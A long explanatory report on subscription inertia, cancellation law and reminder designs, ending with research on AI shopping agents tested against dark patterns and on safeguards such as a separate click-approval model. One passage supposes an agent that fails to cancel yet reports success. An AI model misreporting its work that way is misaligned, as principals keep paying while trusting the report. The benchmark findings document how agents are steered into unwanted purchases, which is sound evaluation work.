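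Germany's law is the best candidate for a study. For services that operate both there and in a neighbouring country without the button, researchers could compare how cancellations, new subscriptions and prices changed in each country after July 2022. This would test Nguyen's prediction about prices and show whether easy cancellation attracts people who now avoid subscribing, as many of the newspaper's readers do.

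### Why an easy exit cannot help until the customer remembers

A cancel button doesn't help people while they have forgotten a charge, but it can save them money later, when they remember it and try to cancel. People who rarely think about a subscription lose the most when an attempt to cancel it fails.

A small extension of the earlier formula shows both effects. Let λ again be the chance that a subscriber reconsiders in a given month, and let r be the chance that an attempt to cancel succeeds. The chance of leaving in any month is then λr, and the expected number of unwanted payments is

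(1 − λr) / λr

The table gives the results for a subscription costing $15 a month.

| Subscriber | Half of attempts fail (r = 0.5) | Every attempt succeeds (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsiders every month (λ = 1) | 1 payment, $15 | None |
| Average in the card study (λ = 0.18) | 10.1 payments, $152 | 4.6 payments, $68 |
| Least attentive service (λ = 0.045) | 43.4 payments, $652 | 21.2 payments, $318 |

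Making cancellation completely reliable removes the whole cost for the fully attentive subscriber and about half of it for the two inattentive ones. Those two save more dollars but still pay $68 and $318, because those charges arrive before they think of cancelling. Only a measure that raises λ or ends the subscription automatically can reduce these remaining charges.

The calculation assumes that people who fail to cancel go back to reconsidering only occasionally. Someone who tries again the next morning would pay less. The card study also inferred attention from when people left, so its λ may already include some failed attempts. If so, the table's middle column overstates the cost.

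In the small UK survey of people with unwanted subscriptions, an easy cancellation process would most directly help the 23% who had tried to cancel and failed. It might also prompt some procrastinators to cancel, so it could probably help a larger share.

### Objections from industry

Accidentally cancelling a burglar alarm service is worse than accidentally cancelling a magazine, because the house may go unprotected. This risk is a better reason to add a confirmation step than to exempt such services from click-to-cancel rules. The German process includes a confirmation step, and the FTC's 2024 standard compared how easy it was to cancel with how easy it was to sign up, and did not require that a single click end the contract.

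Sellers also defend retention offers as a form of price competition. A customer who threatens to leave may get a better deal, and someone who is away for a month may prefer a pause. These offers benefit customers who accept them willingly, but those customers can accept just as easily when a working cancel button sits next to the offer. California's approach therefore keeps most of the benefit and would reduce only the acceptances that depend on customers not seeing how to cancel.

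The law firm Steptoe, in *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking, Seeks Comments by April 13, 2026* (2026), warns that reviving the ban on misrepresentations would "dramatically enlarge" the FTC's power to seek civil penalties. The ban covered any material claim about the product, even one unrelated to billing. This is a good argument for narrowing the ban, but it doesn't count against easier cancelling, which the FTC could require separately.

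In *The FTC's Weak Case Against Uber One Could Cost Consumers*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Coniglio and Nicastro (2026) object to the Uber case itself. They argue that Uber disclosed its terms clearly, including the 48-hour deadline, and that ROSCA is flawed because it leaves no room to weigh a subscription's benefits for competition. Uber One competes with a similar plan from Lyft, and its worldwide membership grew from 6 million in December 2021 to 50 million in March 2026. Coniglio and Nicastro also argue that penalties could reach billions of dollars although the FTC has not shown that Uber knew it was breaking the law.

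Membership growth suggests that many people like the service, but it is weak evidence about how easy it is to cancel, because the total includes anyone who tried to leave and failed. Uber could also offer the same discounts with a visible cancel button. The argument about penalties is stronger. When neither Congress nor a court has said how many screens are too many, a seller may honestly not know where the limit is, and a detailed rule would give it better warning than a lawsuit.

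### When someone else does the cancelling

Companies such as Rocket Money cancel subscriptions for their customers, and AI agents can go through a seller's cancellation pages for a user. ROSCA requires sellers to give consumers a simple way to stop recurring charges, but it does not expressly require them to accept a cancellation from anyone else. Under ordinary agency law, a person can authorise someone else to end a contract for them, but the seller can reasonably ask for proof of that authority.

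Under section 174 of the German Civil Code, a cancellation notice from a customer's representative has no effect if it comes without a written power of attorney and the seller promptly rejects it for that reason. The rule protects people from notices that may be unauthorised, but a seller can also use it to keep a customer from leaving. It is less clear how the rule applies to software that fills in the cancellation page in the customer's own name, because a court might treat the software as the customer's tool and the notice as the customer's own.

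California's privacy law offers a possible model. People can appoint an authorised agent to ask a business to delete their personal data. The business may demand signed permission and check with the person directly, but it cannot refuse a request just because it comes from an agent. A similar rule for subscriptions would let sellers guard against fraud without letting them block customers from cancelling through agents.

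The FTC may take up part of this question, because it asked in its March 2026 notice how outside companies, such as payment processors and subscription managers, affect a customer's ability to cancel. The vacated rule did not specifically address these companies, and Kelley Drye says the issue is especially acute for subscriptions sold through app stores. A customer who subscribed through an app store may have to cancel with the store instead of the company that provides the service, so an agent first has to work out who is billing the customer.

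Extra screens do little to stop software, which can complete 32 actions as readily as two. A seller can obstruct it more effectively by sending a security code to the customer's phone, setting a puzzle designed to block automated visitors, or forbidding automated access in its terms. It can also require a conversation with an employee who will speak only to the account holder. In each case the agent has to ask the customer to step in, and the customer may ignore the request.

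An agent can easily meet a notice deadline if it records the date at sign-up. Under Uber's policy of ending trial benefits on cancellation, it would still have to choose between losing part of the trial by cancelling early and risking a charge by waiting. The agent may also be unable to decide alone whether to accept a retention offer, but the user could decide in advance with an instruction such as "cancel unless they offer it for under $5".

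The worst outcome is that an agent fails to cancel but reports success. On Uber's pages, software that pressed the wrong button would have paused the membership for a month instead of cancelling it. A principal who believed the subscription was over would have less reason to look for the next charge than one who had never tried to cancel. An agent should check that the account shows an end date and look at the next statement before it reports that the subscription is cancelled. The immediate confirmation required in Germany helps by giving both the agent and the principal a record that the seller received the notice.

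Click-to-cancel rules could also limit deliberate blocking of agents. A seller that lets an agent sign up with a saved card and no further checks would struggle to justify requiring a puzzle and a phone call when the same agent tries to cancel. The seller could still say that it needs to prevent strangers from cancelling other people's services. Sending the customer a code would usually be enough for that, though it would interrupt them once.

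## Reminders, forced choices and expiry dates

A forgotten subscription ends only when something reminds the customer of it or stops the charge without the customer having to act. Sellers and lawmakers can arrange this in five main ways. The table starts with the designs that require the least from a customer who wants to keep the service.

| Design | What a satisfied customer must do | What happens if the customer does nothing | Cause of inertia it addresses |
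|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before each charge | Nothing | The charge goes through | Inattention |
| Periodic reminder | Nothing | The charge goes through | Inattention, at intervals |
| Suspension after disuse | Use the service now and then | Charges stop once the account has been idle for a set time | Inattention and switching cost |
| Active choice at intervals | Answer a question | The subscription ends | Inattention, switching cost and procrastination |
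| Automatic expiry | Sign up again | The subscription ends | Inattention, switching cost and procrastination |

Notices and reminders work only if the customer reads them and manages to cancel, so they depend on cancellation being easy. The other three designs stop payments even if the customer does nothing. An active choice or an expiry date also reverses the effect of procrastination, because a customer who puts off the decision stops paying instead of continuing to pay.

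### What better renewal letters achieved

Most British home and motor insurance renews every year at a price the insurer chooses. Insurers typically write to customers about a month beforehand. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, wanted to know whether improving these letters would prompt more people to look for a better deal. *Encouraging consumers to act at renewal* (Adams, Baker and colleagues, 2015) reports randomised trials that tested this with 300,000 customers of one home insurer and two motor insurers.

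Home insurance customers had good reason to act, because at three insurers, people who had stayed for five years paid on average 70% more than new customers. At the one home insurer where the researchers could check claims, long-standing customers did not cost the insurer more than new ones.

| Change to the renewal notice | Effect on switching or negotiating |
|---|---|
| Last year's premium beside the new one (home) | Up 3.2 percentage points |
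| Last year's premium beside the new one (motor) | No significant effect |
| A further reminder two weeks later, by letter, text or email (one motor insurer) | No significant effect |
| Bullet points and simpler language | No relevant effect |
| A leaflet on shopping around, or a glossary | No relevant effect |

The 3.2-point increase means that between 11% and 18% more people switched or negotiated, which implies that between 18% and 29% would have done so anyway. The effect was 1.2 points among the quarter of customers with the smallest price rises and 4.7 points among the quarter with the largest. At the two motor insurers where showing last year's premium made no difference, prices rose by 0% and 5% on average. Showing the premium seems to have worked where it revealed a bad deal, which simpler wording did not do.

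Every customer in these trials already received a renewal letter, so the trials don't show what a reminder achieves when customers would otherwise get no notice. A first reminder about a forgotten streaming service could do much more than a second reminder about car insurance, though it would still miss many people. In a survey by Adams and colleagues, over a quarter of customers either did not remember receiving their renewal notice or had not read it.

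From April 2017, the FCA required insurers to show last year's premium on renewal notices. According to the FCA's *An evaluation of our general insurance renewal transparency intervention*, insurers also had to encourage customers to shop around, with an extra message from the fourth renewal onwards. *Notice the difference*, by the consultancy Frontier Economics, points out that the results across the market were almost the opposite of those in the trial, which had found the largest effect on switching in home insurance and none in motor insurance.

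Renewal prices also fell, and the FCA attributed the fall to insurers responding to the rule. If that is right, even customers who threw the letter away may have benefited. A trial could easily miss this effect, because an insurer has little reason to change its prices when only some of its customers see a new letter for a short time.

### Why sellers leave subscribers alone

Mobile phone companies have found that contacting customers can prompt them to leave. Eser's *Regulating Inertia in a Subscription Economy* describes a field experiment in which a company called customers on unsuitable plans and recommended cheaper ones. About 10% of them left for another company, compared with 6% of similar customers it did not call. In another study, some customers switched after a text message announcing a price cut. The researchers called this the "poking effect" and advised companies not to disturb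 customers even to offer a discount.

A customer who leaves after good news was probably not attached to the old plan, so these results support the idea that inattention keeps people subscribed. They also suggest that sellers will not voluntarily send enough reminders. But contact does not always lead customers to cancel. Three of the ten services in the card-replacement study raised some of their prices by $1 or $2, and Einav and colleagues found a negligible effect on cancellations. Either few subscribers noticed the increases or few minded them.

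Eser proposes requiring reminders for every subscription, however short its term. According to Eser, most US state laws on automatic renewal in 2021 covered only longer contracts, which left out monthly subscriptions. A monthly subscriber can lose as much in a year as an annual one, and twelve small charges are easier to overlook than one large one.

### A forced choice every six months

If reminders are easy to ignore, a rule could instead end the subscription unless the customer confirms it. Einav and colleagues simulated this for each of the ten services they studied. They varied how often subscribers had to choose, from every month to every two years, and compared the seller's revenue in each case with its revenue when subscribers chose every month.

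In the inattention model, forcing a choice every six months removes 45% of the excess revenue that the seller earns from inertia. In the switching-cost model, ending subscriptions by default every six months removes 48%.

These percentages apply only to the extra revenue from inattention. If fully attentive subscribers would bring in $100, subscribers with average inattention bring in $187. Removing 45% of the extra $87 leaves about $148, so total revenue falls by roughly a fifth.

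Only the 45% consists entirely of relief from unwanted payments. In the switching-cost model, renewing takes effort, so part of the 48% comes from people who let a service lapse although they still want it. The paper notes that forcing a monthly choice would make many customers repeat that effort every month. A seller could reduce the effort by making renewal a single click, as the newspaper did for readers whose trials had ended.

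The simulation does not model changes in who signs up, what sellers charge or what they offer. The newspaper experiment suggests that more people might subscribe if they knew that a forgotten subscription would end by itself. Sellers might also raise prices to recover lost revenue, and people who use the service every day would then pay to protect those who forget it. The simulation cannot show which effect would be larger.

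### A worked example

A simple case shows where the savings come from. Take the subscriber from the earlier cost formula, who loses interest for good just before a payment date, and let k be the number of payment dates left before the next forced choice. The forced choice cuts the earlier series off after k payments, so the expected number of unwanted payments is

(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)² + … + (1 − λ)ᵏ

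With λ at 0.18, this comes to 2.9 payments when k is 5, and none when k is 0 because the forced choice comes immediately. If the subscriber is equally likely to lose interest at any point in a six-month cycle, k is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 5. The average is then 1.6 unwanted payments instead of 4.6, or $24 instead of $68 for a $15 subscription.

The next table repeats the calculation for other intervals and for the most and least attentive services in the card study.

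| Forced choice | Expected unwanted payments, λ = 0.50 | λ = 0.18 | λ = 0.045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 | 4.6 | 21.2 |
| Every 12 months | 0.8 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Every 6 months | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Every 3 months | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Even a yearly choice to renew or cancel removes most of the cost of abandoned subscriptions for the least attentive subscribers, who would otherwise keep paying for almost two years. Choosing more often has diminishing returns. A six-monthly choice saves the average subscriber one more payment per abandoned subscription than a yearly one, but it doubles the number of times they must confirm the services they want.

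In this example, a choice every six months removes 64% of unwanted payments at the average λ, well above the 45% in the simulation. One reason for the difference is that many simulated subscribers join when they are barely persuaded and lose interest soon afterwards, with most of the six months still to run. If k is always 5, the reduction is only 37%.

The simulated subscribers can also regain interest before the next forced choice and then renew, so the choice comes too late to prevent the payments they made while uninterested. The subscriber in the example never regains interest, so the next forced choice always ends the subscription. Finally, the 45% summarises ten services, including some whose subscribers are already fairly attentive and gain less from being asked.

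The same calculation works for reminders, except that a reminder ends only some of the unwanted subscriptions that reach it, while a forced choice ends them all. Suppose a reminder every six months leads half of the subscribers who have lost interest to cancel before the next payment. With λ at 0.18 in the other months, the expected number of unwanted payments is 3.1, about halfway between the results for no intervention and a forced choice. If the reminder raises their chance of cancelling by only 3 percentage points, about as much as showing last year's premium raised switching or negotiating in home insurance, the expected number is 4.4, compared with 4.6 without intervention.

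### How card-updating services removed an accidental expiry

Replacing a payment card used to have the unintended effect of forcing customers to choose whether to continue a recurring payment. Card networks now run updating services that can prevent this. The issuing bank reports the new number and expiry date to the network, and the seller gets them, usually through its payment processor, so the next charge goes through without the customer doing anything.

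Automatic card updates save customers from losing a service they want and from re-entering a card number at every site they use. If a customer has forgotten a subscription, the updates also remove what may have been the only interruption to billing in years.

The loss depends heavily on how attentive the subscriber is. If a card lasts three years, its replacement works like a forced choice every 36 months. By the same arithmetic, that reduces the average subscriber's unwanted payments only from 4.6 to 3.9, since most people remember the subscription long before the card expires. For the service with the least attentive subscribers, it reduces them from 21.2 to 10.6, so automatic card updating would cost such a subscriber about $159 on a $15 plan.

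A seller could update card details automatically for customers who use their accounts regularly and ask the others whether they want to continue. This would keep the convenience of automatic updates while still prompting less active customers to reconsider their subscriptions.

### Suspending subscriptions that nobody uses

Einav and colleagues suggest a similar rule that would require sellers of digital goods to get active renewal only for accounts that had been dormant for some time. Someone who watches a streaming service every week would never be asked to renew. Under a stricter version, sellers would automatically stop charging for a dormant account and resume when the customer came back.

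Suppose a service suspends an account after three payments without use, and a subscriber with a λ of 0.18 stops using it on the day they stop wanting it. They make 2.0 unwanted payments on average, which costs them $31 instead of the $68 they would lose without the suspension. This is a little worse than a forced choice every six months, but satisfied customers don't have to confirm anything.

Sellers often have the records needed for a usage test, such as a gym's card swipes or a newspaper's browsing logs. Amazon's refund scheme shows that a company can apply such a test to millions of accounts after the fact.

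Disuse is a poor guide to whether customers still want a service they bought in case they need it, such as a burglar alarm or a file backup. The rule also needs a careful definition of use. An app refreshing in the background should not count, or a seller could keep an account "active" without the customer ever opening it.

No published trial seems to have tested suspension. Einav and colleagues had no data on how much people used the services, so their simulations cover only choices at fixed intervals.

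### The UK's new subscription rules

The United Kingdom has chosen reminders and refunds over forced choices. Most of the duties that its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 places on subscription sellers are not yet in force. The government first planned to bring them into force in spring 2026, then postponed them to spring 2027 at the earliest (Lewis Silkin, *The Consumer Law Revolution continues*, 2026). In August 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham brought the date forward to January 2027 as part of a cost-of-living package (Mann, *UK PM plans end to ‘subscription traps’*, 2026).

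The draft Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026 would take effect on 1 January 2027 if both Houses of Parliament approve them. On 5 December 2026, Subscription Compass' *UK subscription rules January 2027*, a guide for businesses, still described both the regulations and the official guidance as drafts.

#### Reminders

Sellers must send a reminder before the first full payment after a free or discounted trial, and then about every six months. For example, if someone starts a free month on 4 January 2027 and the plan then costs £15 a month, the seller must send one reminder before the payment on 4 February and the next before the payment on 4 August.

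The seller must send each reminder early enough for the customer to decide and cancel. The required information must be more prominent than anything else sent with it, so a message buried in a promotional newsletter would not comply. When a contract is about to renew for a year or more, the Act requires an additional, earlier notice.

In the House of Lords, Lord Black of Brentwood proposed reminders every twelve months instead of six. If a reminder led half of uninterested subscribers to cancel, that change would raise the average subscriber's expected number of unwanted payments from 3.1 to 3.8. Another proposed clause would have let customers opt out of automatic renewal, so that the contract lapsed at the next renewal date. The Act kept the six-month interval and relies on reminders and cooling-off periods rather than a lapse.

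#### Cooling-off periods

A customer has a 14-day cooling-off period to cancel after signing up, and another after a trial turns into a paid plan or a contract renews for a year or more. Ordinary monthly renewals do not start a new one. The later period helps people who ignore the reminder but notice the charge.

The customer normally pays for the part of a service already supplied. Someone who cancels ten days after a £120 annual renewal would owe about £3.30 and get the rest back. The UK government's *Government response to consultation on the implementation of the new subscription contracts* (2026) describes sellers' fears that "binge and cancel" customers would watch many programmes in a few days and then claim most of their money back. The government kept an existing exception that lets customers give up the first cooling-off right when they want digital content immediately, but did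 not extend it to renewals.

The government had considered doing so for customers who actively agreed at renewal, which would have brought the rules closer to a forced choice. Most businesses thought this unworkable, and the government recognised that sellers might have to pause the service while they waited for customers' answers.

#### Cancelling and refunds for missed reminders

Customers who can sign up online must be able to cancel online. The law firm Harper James' *New consumer subscription rules from January 2027* (2026) reports that, under the draft guidance, an email address alone is not enough and compulsory feedback forms are unlikely to comply. Sellers must confirm an online cancellation within 24 hours. They also must not make a customer liable for a renewal before the contract renews, so a 48-hour deadline like Uber's would probably be unlawful.

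If a seller fails to send a reminder, the customer can cancel and, under the government's plan, is presumed to be entitled to a refund of payments made since the failure took effect. For some specified breaches, customers will not have to prove that the breach cost them money. Someone who forgot a subscription would struggle to prove this, because they would have to show what they would have done if reminded. The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition and consumer regulator, can also impose financial penalties.

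#### Who benefits

The government response forecasts £400 million a year in consumer benefits, equal to a quarter of the estimated £1.6 billion in unwanted spending. Ministers also cite a saving of £14 a month for each unwanted subscription. That is roughly the average price of a subscription, so it does not show how many customers will cancel.

The rules cover only contracts made after they take effect, and renewing an older subscription does not bring it under them. The UK's roughly 155 million existing subscriptions, including those their owners have forgotten, will therefore continue without the new reminders. The benefits will grow as people take out new subscriptions.

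### When a wanted service lapses

Automatic renewal keeps insurance cover going. A driver who overlooks a renewal question could have an accident while uninsured, which could cost far more than years of unwanted streaming charges. Someone who relies on regular medicine deliveries could run out. The UK's draft guidance excludes insurance and medical prescriptions from the new rules, along with utilities, telecoms and some charity memberships. The rules only require reminders and never end a contract by default, so excluding insurance does less to prevent gaps in cover than it would under a system of forced choices.

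Accidental lapses could be common even if few people miss a forced choice, because most subscriptions are wanted. The UK government estimates that about 6% are unwanted. If 5% of people with wanted subscriptions missed the first forced choice, it would end about six unwanted subscriptions and nearly five wanted ones out of every 100.

Expiry is still a good trade for a music service, because a customer who finds the music gone can restart it in a minute, while an unwanted subscription might have cost them £14 a month for a long time. It could be a terrible trade for a backup service that deletes old files when payment stops. The case for expiry depends less on how many people miss the question than on what they lose before they notice and whether they can get the service back on the same terms. A grace period would help limit what they lose, and a right to restart at the old price would help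 preserve the terms.

People would also spend time confirming services they want. Confirming 155 million subscriptions twice a year, at a minute each time, would take about five million hours. If an hour is worth £20, that time is worth roughly £100 million, which is substantial but much less than the £1.6 billion of unwanted spending.

More frequent notices would each take less time to deal with, but customers might soon start ignoring them. A person with three monthly subscriptions would receive 36 messages a year if sellers announced every charge, compared with about six under the UK schedule. A notice before each charge is most useful when the amount changes or the charge is unusually large, because the customer then learns something new.

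An AI agent could read all 36 messages and show its principal only those that need a decision. It could also answer renewal questions itself, but an instruction such as "keep my subscriptions running" would turn every forced choice back into automatic renewal. Forced choices would protect the principal only if the agent asked about services the principal no longer seemed to use. If the principal didn't reply, a service they still wanted could end.

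## How AI shopping agents respond to recurring offers

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a water filter at the lowest price. A shop sells the filter for $20 as a one-time purchase, or for $17 with automatic reordering every month. An agent that compares only today's prices picks the reordering offer and saves $3. A price ceiling would not prevent this, because $17 is the cheaper offer.

If the principal wanted only one filter, every payment after the first is unwanted. A principal who notices with probability λ = 0.18 each time, the average in the card-replacement study, makes an average of 4.6 unwanted payments before cancelling. At $17 each, that comes to about $77.

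Reordering pays only if the saving is larger than the expected cost of the later deliveries:

20 − 17 > 17 × (1 − λ) / λ

This requires λ to be above 17/20, or 0.85. The threshold is the discounted price divided by the full price, so a smaller discount requires closer attention. A 5% discount is worth taking only if λ is above 0.95.

Physical deliveries may raise λ, because a parcel on the doorstep is harder to overlook than a charge on a card statement. A spare filter is also worth something. If the principal values each spare at $10, an unwanted delivery wastes only $7 and the threshold falls to 0.70. That is still well above 0.50, the highest estimate for any service in the card study.

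The agent could keep the discount by cancelling after the first delivery, if the seller allows it and something prompts the agent to return to the task.

No published test seems to give agents exactly this choice. But since 2025, researchers have sent agents to shopping sites with free trials, pre-ticked boxes, added items and late charges, and recorded what the agents bought.

### Trials, memberships and added items

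*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), released in October 2025, reports what the researchers call the first systematic evaluation of this kind. They built a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal on which they could switch 14 dark patterns on or off. Six agents, running on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o in the main test, carried out tasks such as buying the best-reviewed water bottle.

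The agents fell for a dark pattern 41% of the time when it was the only one active. The 14 patterns tested included a pop-up selling a premium subscription and a warranty added to the cart alongside the agent's purchase. Tactics that sneak something past the shopper, like the added warranty, worked 34% of the time on average, but rates for individual agents ranged from 0% to 74%.

The researchers also altered the subscription pop-up, for example by replacing the words on its buttons with pictures of the words. The three agents that had completed the task with the original pop-up then did so less often. All three also fell for the pop-up less often after at least some of the changes, and DoBrowser showed the largest drop. A pop-up seems to work partly because an agent can read it. The agent clicks the most obvious button because doing so clears the pop-up.

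*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents and people on 55 real consumer websites. A browser extension inserted dark patterns into the live pages while they worked through a selection of 313 tasks. The five agents ran mostly on 2025 models, including GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They avoided between 62% and 68% of the dark patterns, and the 29 human participants avoided 67.5%. The differences were not statistically significant. The participants were mostly young, well-educated and frequent online shoppers, so other people might do worse.

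The results varied much more by design than by shopper. The table gives one example of each design, but the rates below cover all the examples.

| Design | Example | People avoided it | Agents avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent accept button | "$0 for first month, then $16.99/mo" beside a plainer "No thanks" | 100% | 95–100% |
| Pre-selected option | A $99.99-a-year membership already chosen | 44% | 13–37% |
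| Trick wording | A button reading "I do not want no notification" | 47% | 34–52% |
| Hidden information | An extra fee that appears only after a click | 18% | 8–15% |

Agents almost always declined an offer that was shown openly beside a clear option to refuse, but they usually left a pre-selected option in place, much like the political donors who overlooked a pre-ticked box. Scores for hidden information were low partly because the marking was strict. A shopper who never opened the fee details failed, even if the fee would not have changed their decision.

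The agents' choices also depended on what they could see of a page. Three of the agents received the page's underlying elements as well as a screenshot, and they dismissed at least 93% of pop-up advertisements. The two that received only screenshots dismissed 66%, and they sometimes failed because the close button was faint. The screenshot-only agents did better with advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons. The other agents sometimes examined a button without the small "Advertisement" label above it. An agent could miss a renewal term in the same way if the term were printed beside a button instead of on it.

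*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) reported a much wider gap between agents and people. It used 600 tasks on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. Dark patterns steered agents in 60% to 79% of the generated tasks, depending on the agent, and steered human participants in 31%. On the copies of real sites, the figures were 55% to 71% for agents and 33% for people. The agents, which included GPT-5 and other 2025 models, completed nearly every generated task once the researchers removed the dark patterns, so the tasks were not too hard for them.

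Much of the disagreement between these two studies is about social pressure, such as a message that many others are buying. In Cuvin and colleagues' tests, it worked on agents at least 60% of the time and on people 18% of the time. In Guo and colleagues' tests, both agents and people resisted it more than 90% of the time.

The two studies found similar results for the designs that matter most for recurring charges, which worked on more than half of people and mostly on a larger share of agents. In the live-website study, pre-selected options worked on 56% of people and 63% to 87% of agents. In the other study, sneaked-in costs and commitments worked on 55% of people and 50% to 86% of agents.

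*Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, June 2026) tested agents running mostly on 2025 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each agent was given 45 shopping tasks, and the shop's pages were altered during the purchase. One alteration added an item the agent had not chosen, such as a donation, to the cart. When given a general warning that websites might not be trustworthy, all five agents paid for the extra item every time they reached that stage. The study did not include human shoppers for comparison.

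Pre-ticked boxes did much less harm in *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026), a standard set of test tasks that first appeared in July 2026 and that Liu later rebuilt with new results. It tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, released between August 2025 and August 2026. Each agent booked or bought something for a simulated user whose standing instructions included a ban on extras they had not asked for. When the user did not want a pre-ticked extra, agents bought it in 11% of bookings. No agent bought an unwanted extra when the box started empty.

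Ticking the box by default also helped some users who wanted the extra. Agents left it out of 22% of these bookings when the box was already ticked, compared with 40% when it was empty. Automatic renewal can similarly help users who want to keep a subscription and harm those who don't.

Several differences could explain why 11% is so far below the earlier rates. The models were mostly newer, the pages were plain text, and the user had ruled out extras in advance. No study has varied these one at a time.

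### Costs that appear late

A $1 trial that becomes $50 a month looks cheap until the shopper sees the monthly price. The tests closest to this situation involve ordinary purchases whose full cost appears late.

Shi and colleagues raised the total at checkout to 120% of the correct amount. Agents given only the general warning always paid it. Agents given an explicit rule to check the arithmetic and stop if the total looked wrong still paid 75% to 100% of the time. GPT-5.1 missed every 20% increase but caught more of the errors when the total was 150% or 200% of the correct amount.

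*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, September 2026) tested shopping agents from five model families in nine marketplaces built for the study. Every price and attribute was accurate and available before purchase. The marketplaces steered agents only through presentation, using eight methods that included sponsored placement, pre-selected options and prices that rose as the purchase went on. In each of the 52 tasks, exactly one product best met the user's request. Agents bought that product 78.6% of the time with the steering switched off and 17.3% of the time with all eight methods switched on.

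The researchers call this a stress test, since real shops may not use every method at once. They also tried each method alone on GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, at low reasoning effort. Without steering, it bought the best product every time. Sponsored placement cut its success rate to 63%, and late-appearing prices to 83%. Pre-selected options and bundles each lowered it by no more than 10 percentage points.

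GPT-5.6 Terra, a less capable model in the same series, did much worse when search results showed the price of a product's basic version and only the product's own page showed the price of the version the user had asked for. Terra bought the product with the misleading search price in 35 of 60 attempts. An agent would make the same error if it compared one seller's trial price with another seller's regular price.

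When a request gave two preferences equal weight, such as a light laptop and a long battery life, GPT-5.6 Sol usually favored the one listed first. In 86 of 100 attempts, it bought whichever of the products it had looked at was best on that preference. A principal who asks for something "cheap, and preferably no subscription" may therefore get a cheap subscription. Making "no subscription" a firm requirement would make this less likely.

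### Whether more capable agents are easier to steer

In two studies, more capable agents were often more susceptible to dark patterns. Cuvin and colleagues compared four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-VL and found that dark patterns worked on the smallest 39% of the time and on the largest 74% of the time. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason longer raised the rate from 38% to 71%, but longer reasoning made no difference for OpenAI's o3. Ersoy and colleagues found that two of the agents best at completing tasks, Skyvern and BrowserUse, were the most susceptible, at around 70%.

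Weaker agents avoid some dark patterns, such as a warranty offered at checkout, partly because they often fail before reaching them. Ersoy and colleagues reviewed 50 recordings in which weaker agents had avoided a dark pattern but failed their task. In most of them, the agent had got stuck or stopped early.

Longer reasoning can also give a sales message more chances to influence an agent's choice. In one task, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to buy the best air fryer and saw a pop-up urging it to secure a particular one. When allowed only a little reasoning, it dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought a different air fryer. When allowed much more, it also closed the pop-up, but later took the message as a sign that the product might be worthwhile and bought it.

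How models rank also depends on whether a test counts the dark patterns they trigger or the tasks they complete. The largest Qwen2.5-VL model triggered more dark patterns than the smallest but also reached the user's goal more often, in 39% of tasks compared with 12%.

Later work mostly finds the opposite. In Liu's tests, larger models generally served the user better in both model families that came in several sizes. This was only partly because they were better at finishing bookings. The smallest of Google's Gemma 4 models mishandled the pre-ticked extra in 25% of cases, while the largest never did.

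Li and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that more capable models now resist steering better. In their general shop, with all eight steering methods on and reasoning effort set to low, GPT-5 never bought the best product, GPT-5.5 bought it 12% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol bought it 52% of the time. Greater reasoning effort raised Sol's figure to 90%. Sol had bought the best product every time without steering, so the gain from reasoning reflects better resistance to steering and not just better product selection.

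The earlier result may still hold for deceptive designs, because the newer marketplaces contained no false claims. Models also seem to get better at resisting visible tricks first. When given the general warning in the tests by Shi and colleagues, GPT-4o clicked on a standard pop-up 53% of the time and GPT-5.1 never did, but both paid for every added item.

Greater capability did not protect Sol from steering in a very large shop either. The shop had 2,112 products over 88 pages of results. At high reasoning effort, Sol bought the best product 90% of the time without steering. In all 50 attempts with steering, it stopped on the first page and failed to buy the best product. AI companies have since released stronger models, so these scores may understate what the best agents can do.

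### Instructions, warnings and separate checks

The simplest safeguard is to tell the agent to be careful. A more elaborate one is to have a second model check the agent's clicks before they are made. Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained such a model in *Don't Click That*. It examines the screenshot, the task and the proposed click, and blocks any click it judges deceptive or useless. Training penalized the model about ten times as heavily for approving a deceptive click as for blocking a good one.

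| Safeguard | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General warning about untrustworthy sites | Shi and colleagues | Agents still paid for added items every time |
| Definitions and examples of dark patterns | Cuvin and colleagues | Dark patterns worked 12% less often |
| Instructions for avoiding one particular dark pattern | Ersoy and colleagues | Dark patterns worked 32% less often, but still 43% of the time |
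| Second model that points out dark patterns | Cuvin and colleagues | Dark patterns worked 29% less often |
| Explicit rules for the checkout | Shi and colleagues | Agents paid for added items 11% to 27% of the time |
| Checklist of the user's interests | Liu | Fully correct results rose by 9 and 5 percentage points in two models |
| Fixed record of the request and a check before buying | Li and colleagues | Best purchases by GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 12% to 67% |
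| Separate model that approves each click | Zhang and colleagues | Deception fell from 23.5% to 1.5% of tasks for one agent |

The tests differ too much to rank these safeguards precisely, but specific instructions were clearly more effective than general ones. The checkout rules told agents to allow memberships, donations and warranties only if the user had explicitly requested them. A user would want an agent to make a similar check before a recurring purchase.

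The explicit rules reduced task completion. On tasks with added items, GPT-5.1 completed 53% under the general warning and only 9% under the explicit rules. It sometimes removed the unwanted item and finished the purchase, but usually the purchase did not go through. A principal is better off with no purchase than with a hidden membership, but then still has to do the shopping.

In the marketplaces that Li and colleagues built, a structured safeguard helped shopping agents more than putting the same guidance into their instructions. The safeguard first turned the user's request into a fixed list of requirements and preferences. Before buying, the agent could call a tool that made it justify its search and look for missing facts, such as the full price. The agent took 2.6 times as long with the full safeguard as with none. With only the written guidance, it worked for nearly as long, but Terra's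 success rose only to 30%.

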